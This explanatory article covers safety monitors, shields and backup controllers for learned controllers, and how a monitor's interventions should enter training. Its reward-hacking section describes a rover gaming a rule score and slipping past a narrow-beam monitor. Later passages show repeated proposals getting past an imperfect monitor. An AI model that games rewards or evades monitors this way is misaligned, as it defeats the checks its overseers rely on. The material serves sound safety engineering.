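# Feeding a safety monitor's output back into a learned controller, in training and at runtime

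## How a monitor's output can reach a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network trained to choose actions, whereas older controllers follow rules written by a programmer. It may steer a car, fire the thrusters of a docking spacecraft or issue the next command in a software task. A monitor is a separate component that judges what the controller does, using written rules, a physical model or a second AI model. Engineers use the monitor's output to correct actions before they take effect, and they also feed it into the controller's training. Both methods are in use today, and they interact because correcting actions during training also changes the data the controller learns from.

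Engineers pair a learned controller with a monitor because they can rarely prove much about the network itself. Civil aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the complexity of neural-network controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. But if a monitor only has to check whether the vehicle can still stop in time, engineers can verify it once, and the proof still holds after the network is retrained. Runtime assurance is the practice of checking an untrusted controller during operation and overriding it when safety requires. The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than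 ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive.

The learned controller outputs a proposed action, and the executed action is the one carried out after the monitor has acted. The two are usually identical. An intervention occurs when the monitor changes or blocks the proposed action. The substitute often comes from a backup controller, a simple, trusted program that takes over when the learned controller proposes something unsafe. A shield is a monitor that engineers build from a formal specification of what must never happen, and it blocks or replaces any action that could violate that specification. A safety filter is a monitor that works on continuous quantities, such as force or steering angle, and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, usually the one closest to the proposal.

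Any guarantee depends on the model behind the monitor. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield will not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly lists as harmless.

### Reinforcement learning and its training record

Many of these controllers learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. At each time step, the controller receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a formula written by the designer gives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the controller's network to increase the total reward over a run. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy, and often use that word for the controller itself. Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will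 follow from a given action in a given state.

Each step adds a row to a training record, typically containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm learns only from these rows. So when a monitor changes an action, someone has to decide which action and which reward to record, and much of what the controller learns depends on that decision.

An on-policy algorithm learns only from rows produced by the current version of the controller and discards them after the update. An off-policy algorithm stores rows and reuses them, including rows produced by an earlier version of the controller and rows whose actions came from another source, such as a monitor.

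### Where the monitor's output can enter

The most direct route is a runtime override. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts overrides by what happens to the unsafe proposal. The monitor can replace it with a safe action that need not be related to it, such as full braking. It can also move the proposal to the closest safe action, or act earlier and offer the controller only safe options. An override by itself does not change the network, so the controller will make the same proposal again in the same situation.

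An intervention penalty is an amount subtracted from the controller's reward in training whenever the monitor has to step in. It discourages the controller from proposing actions that trigger the monitor, but does not prevent it from doing so. In an example from Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller loses 100 points for a collision, but may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or if the critic's estimates are poor. Engineers who need a guarantee therefore have to keep some form of override alongside the penalty.

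Designers can also train the controller on the executed action, writing the monitor's substitute action into the training record as if the controller had chosen it.

A monitor can supply the reward itself, without overriding the controller's actions. Engineers can state a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the car always keeps its distance" or "the light eventually turns green". Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that convert such a formula into a number for how strongly a run satisfies or violates it, and use that number as the reward. These methods need no explicit model of the vehicle or its surroundings. However, the controller takes dangerous actions during training, and the finished controller has no formal guarantee.

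Controllers that are language models can take the monitor's verdict as text. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, a monitor checks each tool call (a request to run some program or service) before it runs, and either passes it, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. The agent may retry up to a set limit, after which the call stays blocked and a human gets an alert. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a similar loop for agents that operate a computer's interface. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent proposes another from the same state. Text feedback at runtime can improve later proposals without changing the network's weights, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) notes of earlier self-critique methods. A monitor of a language model may also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts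 or answers.

### One braking step and the records it can leave

For example, a rover is moving at 4 m/s toward an obstacle 5 m ahead. It can brake at 2 m/s², so its stopping distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and braking deceleration a, is 16/4 = 4 m. The controller picks a new action every 0.5 s, and it now proposes to hold speed.

At this moment the rover is safe with 1 m to spare. Holding speed for one step would carry it 2 m forward and leave 3 m, with the rover still at 4 m/s and still needing 4 m. Nothing it did afterwards with its brakes could prevent a collision; full braking from that point ends in an impact at 2 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues draw the same distinction for a car approaching a wall, which may not have hit the wall yet and may already be unable to avoid it. So the monitor must brake now. Full braking for half a second covers 1.75 m and brings the speed down to 3 m/s. That leaves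 3.25 m against a stopping distance of 2.25 m, and the spare metre is intact. (A safety filter that looks for the nearest safe action would brake much more gently, at about 0.94 m/s², and would use up the spare metre.)

All of this assumes the brakes work as modelled. If ice halves the braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 8 m, and a monitor that still calculates with 2 m/s² intervenes too late.

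Suppose now that the reward is one point per metre of progress and that an intervention costs 3 points. For a rule score, take the spare distance at the end of the step: metres to the obstacle minus metres needed to stop. The single step from 5 m and 4 m/s can then produce any of these records:

| Arrangement | Action recorded | Reward recorded | Next state recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, in simulation | hold speed | 2 | 3 m, 4 m/s |
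| Override only | hold speed | 1.75 | 3.25 m, 3 m/s |
| Override and intervention penalty | hold speed | −1.25 | 3.25 m, 3 m/s |
| Override, executed action recorded | brake | 1.75 | 3.25 m, 3 m/s |
| Rule score as reward, no override | hold speed | −1 | 3 m, 4 m/s |

Without a monitor, the row on its own makes holding speed look good, because it earns 2 points. The designer's penalty for crashing appears only in later rows, when the rover crashes. The controller has to crash, probably many times, before the critic links that penalty to the decision made at 5 m.

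The override-only row pairs "hold speed" with the consequences of braking. A controller trained on it learns that holding speed 5 m from an obstacle is harmless, when a proposal to brake would have produced the same result. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain that, in general, many proposals collapse onto one executed action, and a critic can come to overvalue the unsafe ones. The row still accurately describes the rover and monitor taken together. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield that never changes is mathematically part of the environment, so an algorithm that converges without it also converges with it. However, the resulting policy may work only with that shield in place.

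With the penalty, the row marks holding speed as a bad proposal but does not contain the better one, which the controller has to find by trial and error. A graded penalty helps a little. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deducts the distance between the proposed and executed actions. For the rover, this is 2 points for holding speed and 1.5 for proposing to brake at 0.5 m/s², which is still too weak but closer to the executed action.

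Recording the executed action gives the controller a correct example of what to do at 5 m, but no information about what would have gone wrong. Krasowski and colleagues reason that off-policy learning should cope well with an action the controller did not choose, whereas on-policy learning is designed for actions the controller chose itself and probably does better with the proposed action. They also list a combination, with one row for the penalised proposal and another for the safe substitute. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a further option, in which the engineers add an estimate of what the rejected action would have done. For the rover, this is a row with "hold speed" and a predicted next state of 3 m at 4 m/s, which lets the controller learn about the danger without the rover entering that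 state.

Sources appear to disagree about which action to store. Bista holds that the critic should train on the executed action, since that is the one that moved the system. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires storing the proposed action for the controller whenever a penalty applies. Both can be right, as the rover example shows. Storing "brake" with the penalised reward of −1.25 would punish the rover for braking, so the penalty should be stored with the proposal that caused it. The physical outcome, however, came from the executed action, so the same paper stores that action in a separate record, from which it learns a model of the physics.

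The rule-score row gives −1 for holding speed, where braking would have earned +1. This score arrives immediately, before any crash. Text feedback produces no such row. A monitor could return "5 m to obstacle, 4 m needed to stop, brake now", but a rover keeps moving while its controller chooses another action. The propose-again loop is better suited to software tasks, where the state usually doesn't change in the meantime.

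### Reward hacking, masking and dependence on the monitor

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes agents that satisfy the task as defined but not as its designers intended. A rover trained only on the rule score can score very well without ever delivering anything, because spare distance is greater when it stands still than when it drives, and greater again when it backs away. The intervention penalty can be exploited too. If the monitor measures distance with a narrow forward beam, a rover that approaches at a slight angle keeps the obstacle outside the beam and clips it with its side, without triggering an intervention or incurring a penalty.

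Masking occurs when a fault in the controller goes unseen because the monitor corrects it or the score in use doesn't measure it. A rover that always proposes to hold speed will finish every run without a collision if its monitor works. Counting collisions won't reveal the fault, but counting interventions would reveal it immediately. Masking also affects learning. Gadipudi and colleagues observe that the filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions from the learning algorithm and keeps near-collision states out of the training data. The state "3 m away at 4 m/s" never occurs in the rover's record, so the controller gets no practice handling it. Masking can also happen without a monitor that intervenes. If the score counts only collisions, a rover that regularly passes two centimetres from a person gets a perfect score.

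A controller depends on the monitor if it is safe or successful only while the monitor is on. The hold-speed rover is an extreme case. It stops a metre short of the obstacle with the monitor on, but hits the obstacle after 1.25 seconds with it off. Hamilton and colleagues test for dependence by freezing the trained controller and evaluating it with the monitor on and with it off. If reward and success drop sharply without the monitor, the controller has become dependent. The runs without the monitor must take place in simulation or somewhere a crash does no harm. They should also cover the situations in which the monitor would have acted, because a rover that meets no obstacles passes the test whatever it has learned.

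How much a controller's reliance on its filter matters depends on the design. Bista notes that a controller may never learn the safety rule if the filter is used only after training, and may come to rely on the filter if it is used during training. Some researchers accept this reliance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a controller can train without any knowledge of the filter and lose nothing in the long run, provided the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately keeps the same filter in training and deployment so that the controller learns to work with it and avoid needless overrides. Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter by deployment because, in a team of robots, it needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step, and the number of constraints it must solve grows with the square of the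 team's size.

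## A shield built from temporal logic

The shield comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove systems obey their specifications. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically for a learned controller. An engineer supplies a rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment, and a program works out which actions to allow in every situation. One of the paper's examples, a hot-water tank, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

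The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The controller must learn when to open and close the valve so that the heater uses little energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

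### The rule and the model

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so XX refers to two steps ahead. With steps of one second, the rule for the tank is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, the line about closing requires it to stay closed for two more steps, or three seconds in all. The line about opening is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped.

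This rule is a safety property because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair it. "The tank eventually fills" is not a safety property, because however long the tank has gone unfilled, it might still fill later.

The program also needs a model of how the water level can change, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the abstraction. For each level and valve setting, it lists every level that could come next. It contains no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because the rule doesn't depend on it. The abstraction can be coarse and include behaviour that the real tank never shows, as long as it includes everything the real tank can do.

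### Solving the game

To find the allowed actions, the program treats control as a game between two players. The system player picks valve settings, and the environment player picks any next water level that the abstraction permits. The system player loses if the rule is ever broken. Planning as if the environment were an opponent covers the worst case.

The program solves the game backwards, first marking the states in which the rule has already failed. It then marks every state from which the environment player can force a move into a marked state, whatever the system player does, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and from any of them the system player can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

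The game for the tank has 602 states, and its solution can be checked with simple arithmetic. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and none flows out. From 93 litres the level reaches 99 at worst, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Neither threshold is written in the rule. A monitor that only compared the current level with 100 would react too late, because the valve could not yet be closed.

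Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule and always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that it blocks no more than the abstraction requires. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would carry a risk of violation whatever the controller did afterwards. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, so the shield tends to be stricter.

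### Before or after the controller chooses

A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Later papers call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*), but its corrections can bias what the controller learns. Engineers can also add post-shielding to a controller that has already finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest refining post-shielding by having the controller rank several actions and the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one.

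Adding a shield only after training can be expensive. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained cruise controllers to follow another car closely without hitting it. A controller that chose among safe actions throughout training ended with a cost of 6,912, against 11,371 for one that trained freely and received its shield at deployment. The latter had learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting. (Brorholt and colleagues use "post-shielding" for this late addition, so their result does not compare the two arrangements during training.)

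### What the learner is told about a replaced action

Suppose the tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed, and the controller proposes to open it. A post-posed shield keeps it closed, and the heater's energy use in that second gives a reward of −2. The controller can record −2 for "keep closed", the action that was taken. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for what to record for "open".

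One option is to give "open" an intervention penalty, say −10. The other is to give it −2, the reward of the action actually taken.

The second option makes the two actions indistinguishable, as in the rover's override-only record. Q-learning, an algorithm used in several of the experiments, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

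r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With the shield on, "open" and "keep closed" lead to the same r and the same s′. Both estimates therefore settle on the same number, and whichever happens to be slightly higher when training stops becomes the controller's choice. This is harmless while the shield is on. Without the shield, the controller may well open the valve at 95 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have taken in 6 more litres and overflowed.

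Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, because a controller that always has a shield never needs to avoid unsafe proposals. They say the shield must stay on after training under either option, because even punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. For example, the controller may never have proposed an unsafe action in some rare state during training, and so never been punished for it.

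Pre-shielding leaves a similar gap. The controller never tries the forbidden action, so it never sees a bad result from it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether penalties would help. They trained controllers to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake without a shield, with a shield that only blocked risky moves, and with an "informed" shield that also recorded a negative reward for every blocked move. The shielded controllers did better during training. But in most of the experiments their final policies were less safe than those of controllers trained without any shield, and this was true even with the penalties. A likely reason is that an informed shield penalises a risky move without letting the game continue from it, so the controller gets no practice at escaping from trouble. (Hamilton and colleagues measured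 this kind of dependence across 880 agents.)

### Violations and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on five tasks, counting the two grid worlds separately.

| Task | Rule | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | Violations during training | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | Violations during training | No violations, faster learning |
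| Simulated car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | No guarantee of obeying the rule | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | As above | Best policy found slowly | Best policy found much sooner |

Computing the shield took two seconds or less in every task with a reported time. In the grids, learning was faster partly because the controller made more updates, not only because it avoided crashes. With a ranking of three actions, it could update up to four estimates in a single step.

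In the 15×9 grid, only the controller that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. Those that were punished, or that proposed one action at a time, learned a worse one. This is a reason to use the executed action's reward instead of a punishment if the shield will stay on. None of these experiments tested the trained controller with its shield off.

Pranger and Könighofer's newer experiments show why reward alone is a poor measure of safety. In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, their unshielded controller reached a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training. Against a patrolling opponent, the unshielded controller never learned to avoid the opponent, while the shielded one quickly learned to reach its goal.

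### What the guarantee covers

The proof covers the controller and shield together, not the controller alone, and it assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Under these conditions, it holds from the first training step, however badly the controller has learned.

It also does not cover an environment that departs from the abstraction. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second. The program only has to handle environments that fit its model, so it counts any mismatch as a win for the system player. A shield built exactly this way would therefore stop restricting anything once it observed a jump in level that the model rules out. An engineer would be wise to treat such a mismatch as an alarm.

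Alshiekh and colleagues add that, for learning to converge with a shield in place, the controller's input generally needs to include the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. In the tank, the input would need to include how recently the valve had switched, because that determines which actions are available.

### The later assessment

Könighofer and Bloem, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, reassessed the method with three colleagues in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025). The article lists two main advantages. A shield with absolute guarantees prevents every violation of its rule during training and deployment, and controllers often need fewer samples because they avoid exploring unsafe regions. But a shield can slow learning, since visiting unsafe states can help a controller generalise. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked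 "collision" also cannot make the drone's camera recognise a building.

The article also discusses shields that tolerate a small risk, which are useful when no action is completely safe. In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered a package in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% chance of a crash within the next 20 steps let it take a shorter route, and it learned faster and earned more reward. However, a controller that takes a small, permitted risk at every step can exceed the limit over the whole flight, because the shield assesses each action separately and assumes that the controller will be as careful as possible afterwards.

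Shields are still rare in reinforcement learning research. Pranger and Könighofer blame the lack of convenient tools and the work of building models, and their software still handles only small state spaces. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers seldom know the relevant dynamics in advance, so it builds the model from samples, which gives safety with high confidence instead of certainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as new data arrives, but collecting that data can mean trying actions the current shield forbids.

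### When the state is only partly visible

The tank's shield can read the water level, but a robot with poor sensors may not be able to tell where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this by tracking every state that fits the robot's observations and actions so far. The shield allows an action only if the robot can still guarantee its safety afterwards, whichever of those states it is in. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions between states are possible, but not how likely they are.

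In one maze, an unshielded controller could not determine which column it was in. It estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733, because south was much better from one of the possible columns. It went south twice, hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. A shield would have blocked the move into the trap.

The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states, so these shields are hard to compute for large environments. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. For one maze with 401 states, the single-shield method ran out of time, while the compositional method finished in 1,605 seconds.

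The 2022 study also tested the effect of removing the shield. The controllers trained with it for 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives violations averaged over six grid tasks, with 5,000 episodes and at most one violation per episode.

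| Arrangement | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

If all 1,867 violations came in the 4,000 episodes after the shield was suddenly removed, the controller broke the rule in almost half of those episodes, compared with 63% for a controller that never had a shield. Phasing the shield out worked far better, which seems at odds with the Snake results. The difference may be that some unsafe moves went ahead during the phase-out, so the controller experienced their actual consequences instead of a penalty for a move that never happened.

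Those lessons came from real violations, which are acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not on a road. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overcautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Their controllers kept the component that tracks the possible states, so they still relied on part of the monitoring system after the phase-out.

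## Neural Simplex: retraining the controller while a backup drives

Carr and colleagues' controllers learned to manage without a shield because some unsafe actions went ahead and had real consequences. A machine that can break has to learn this without carrying out unsafe actions. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, when the monitor rejects an action, a backup controller takes over and a program simulates what the rejected action would have done. The learned controller trains on the simulated result while the backup drives.

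### The original Simplex architecture

Neural Simplex extends Simplex, a 1990s design for upgrading control software while a machine keeps running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the design on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, and a simpler backup controller that engineers have certified. A decision module, the monitor, switches control between them.

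Sha, one of its developers, illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster program. They allow the faster program to reorder the list but not to add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the faster program is.

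A physical controller is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Under Sha's rule, the monitor checks only whether the backup could still stabilise the machine after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its main flight software is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

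The backup therefore determines how much freedom the advanced controller has. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to give it more freedom by switching between several certified backups, each suited to different conditions.

In early Simplex systems, the advanced controller stayed off after a rejected command until a person re-enabled it. It would then have made the same mistake again.

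### When control changes hands

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and a module that retrains the network while the backup drives. Both rely on the recoverable region, the largest set of safe states from which the backup can keep the machine in that set forever. An action is unrecoverable if it would take the machine outside this region within one time step.

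The forward switching condition hands control to the backup. Writing f(s, a) for the state that follows action a in state s, and R for the recoverable region, it must satisfy:

```
f(s, a) is outside R  →  FSC(s, a) is true
```

If the machine behaves predictably, the monitor can check this by simulating one step. Otherwise it can compute every state the machine might reach in one step, or shrink the region by the maximum distance the machine could move in that time.

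The reverse switching condition returns control to the network. It must be stricter than "the forward condition is false", partly for safety. The network takes over as soon as the reverse condition holds, without a separate forward check on that step, so the reverse condition has to rule out an unrecoverable action by itself.

The other reason is to stop control switching back and forth between the network and the backup. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, for example, has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stay 0.2 m from obstacles, with 0.01 m added for gaps between its sensors. By the usual braking-distance formula, it needs 0.41 m of clearance at top speed and 0.21 m at rest. Suppose it is 0.45 m from an obstacle at top speed when the backup takes over. It stops 0.25 m away, where it could still move forward slowly and brake in time. If the network regained control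 there and accelerated fully towards the obstacle, the backup would have to take over again on the second step.

Phan and colleagues instead require 0.81 m of clearance before returning control to the network, which rules out another forward switch for at least four steps. To reach that clearance, the backup stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives away. For their other two systems, the monitor simulates the network for ten steps and returns control only if no step would trigger the forward condition. This simulation also tests whether the retraining has worked.

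### Training on an action that never happened

While the backup drives, the network runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing actions that have no effect on the machine. At each step, the retraining module simulates the network's proposal and stores the current state, the proposed action, the simulated next state and a reward. An unrecoverable proposal gets a large negative reward, and any other proposal gets the ordinary reward for performance.

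When the learned controller proposes an unrecoverable action, the training record matches the row with a predicted next state in the opening rover example, with a penalty added. Phan and colleagues leave the backup's action out of the record because a network trained to copy the backup may also copy its cautious, slow driving.

They use DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions that can learn from disconnected rows like these. Retraining worked better when they kept the data from initial training, collected rows at every step, including those when the network was driving, and added random noise to the shadow proposals but not to the commands sent to the machine.

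Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a monitor's guarantee still holds after such retraining. If the monitor would accept no dangerous action and the backup is sound, the guarantee holds however the controller changes, even if it becomes malicious. A monitor that is only right about each action most of the time is much weaker. If it accepts 5% of bad actions and its errors are independent, a controller that keeps proposing bad actions has a 40% chance of getting one accepted within 10 tries and a 92% chance within 50.

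Neural Simplex allows one proposal per step, so it avoids this problem. But retraining is also a kind of search. If the monitor's model wrongly classifies a dangerous action as recoverable, the network receives no penalty for that action and could learn to choose it more often.

### The pendulum comparison

Phan and colleagues tested their choice of training record on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the pole must stay within 15° of vertical. They trained networks for one million time steps with each of two algorithms, DDPG and the on-policy TRPO.

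Some networks trained on the backup's actions. Whenever one of these networks proposed an unrecoverable action, the backup's action replaced it both on the cart and in the training record, and the run continued. Other networks trained on their own rejected actions, with a penalty. After a rejection, the backup brought the run to a safe end without adding its actions to the record.

Every network was then tested from the same 1,000 random starting states. Each run lasted up to 500 steps but ended at the first unrecoverable action, so the backup could not take over and mask the fault.

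| Algorithm | Trained on | Test runs with an unrecoverable action | Average length (steps) | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Backup's actions | 1,000 | 15.15 | 112.53 |
| TRPO | Own actions, with penalty | 0 | 500 | 4,603.97 |
| DDPG | Backup's actions | 1,000 | 14.56 | 61.52 |
| DDPG | Own actions, with penalty | 0 | 500 | 4,596.04 |

Networks trained with random recoverable actions in place of unrecoverable ones also failed all 1,000 tests, so the problem was not specific to this backup.

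The likely explanation is the gap already seen in the rover's record of executed actions, which did not show what the controller's own choices would have led to. DDPG's critic had to estimate the value of those choices without data on their outcomes. Because DDPG moves the network towards the actions the critic rates highest, an overestimate could persist indefinitely. TRPO is also poorly suited to learning from actions the network did not choose, because it is an on-policy algorithm.

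With the penalty, a bad proposal lost the controller many points, mostly because it ended the run. The pendulum's reward formula gives 0 points for an unrecoverable action and up to 10 for a good step, but a mistake at step 15 also loses up to 4,850 points, before discounting, over the remaining 485 steps.

The result is striking, but the comparison changes two things at once. Ending a run also moves the pendulum to a new random start, so the penalised networks probably saw more varied situations. There was also only one training run for each combination of algorithm and record. (Hamilton and colleagues' 880 agents give a broader comparison of training set-ups.)

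In a separate pendulum test, Phan and colleagues retrained a network during operation. They had deliberately stopped its initial training early, and by itself it produced an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 runs. They then ran it with the backup from 2,000 starting states. The backup had to take over in only 28 of those runs, so most of the repair must have happened very early. After 4,477 updates, the network passed all 1,000 tests alone.

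### The rover and the artificial pancreas

The rover had to reach a target through a field of 12 round obstacles. Its network had already trained for 5 million steps. The rover received 10,000 points for reaching the target and a 20,000-point penalty for an unrecoverable action. Every other step carried a penalty that grew with the rover's distance from the target.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one update to the network at each step. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup on 1,000 starting positions. For comparison, they also tried continuing the original training instead of retraining the network while the backup drove.

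| Network | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more updates of initial training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| 3 million more | 78 | 43 | 879 |

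About 71,000 retraining updates improved the controller far more than 3 million extra updates of initial training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining's focus on states the rover actually reaches, especially near the switching boundary, whereas initial training starts from random positions. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the table does not measure how well the improvement carries over to a new field. The rover still needs its backup because 8 of 1,000 runs ended in failure.

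The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, and low glucose is the more urgent danger. The controller cannot remove excess insulin after delivering it, and the most the backup can do is switch off the pump. Because insulin takes time to act, the monitor simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again, and checks the lowest glucose level in the simulation.

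The researchers again started with a deliberately under-trained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. When tested without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did, and the average reward rose from 824 to 2,402. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since the method updates the network at every step the backup is in control.

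The pendulum and pancreas results show that retraining can quickly repair a poor controller. The rover result is better evidence that retraining can improve a controller that already works fairly well.

### When learning from corrections does work

Other researchers have trained controllers on a monitor's substitute actions with good results. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) starts from a design much like Simplex. Before allowing an action, the monitor simulates the backup from the resulting state and checks that it can reach a safe resting point. If it can't, the standard design hands control to the backup, which often just stops the machine, so the controller learns little about finishing its task.

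Their version uses a planner instead. It searches for a sequence of actions, five steps long in most experiments, that stays within the recoverable region and earns the most reward. That reward includes the controller's estimate of the reward after the last step. The planner can steer around an obstacle where a simple backup would brake, and it gets better as the controller's estimates improve. If it finds no plan, the simple backup takes over.

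For each intervention, Banerjee and colleagues record two rows of training data. One contains the rejected action with a large penalty and no next state, and the other contains the planner's action with its real result. Krasowski and colleagues list the same pair. The pendulum networks that failed were trained without penalised rows.

On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the monitor intervened about 21 times per run with the planner-based design, compared with 90 with the standard one. The difference was largest in one version of a task where the goal sits inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. There the planner-based design had 24.2 interventions per run and an average reward of 13.0, compared with 239.8 and −0.9 for the standard design. The standard backup kept pushing the agent away from the first opening, and most of the controllers trained with it never learned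 to get through.

None of the reported experiments removes the penalised row, so they do not show how much each row contributes. The quality of the correction matters, since a planner that looked only one step ahead did much worse than one that looked five steps ahead. The planner needs an exact, deterministic model of the environment, and it took 0.4 seconds per step in the researchers' unoptimised code, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

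The two papers also use different standards of success. Banerjee and colleagues left the monitor on during testing and counted interventions. The pendulum test ended at the first intervention, so a controller that needs 24 per run would fail it. Banerjee and colleagues showed that a controller can learn to need fewer interventions, while the penalised pendulum networks needed none.

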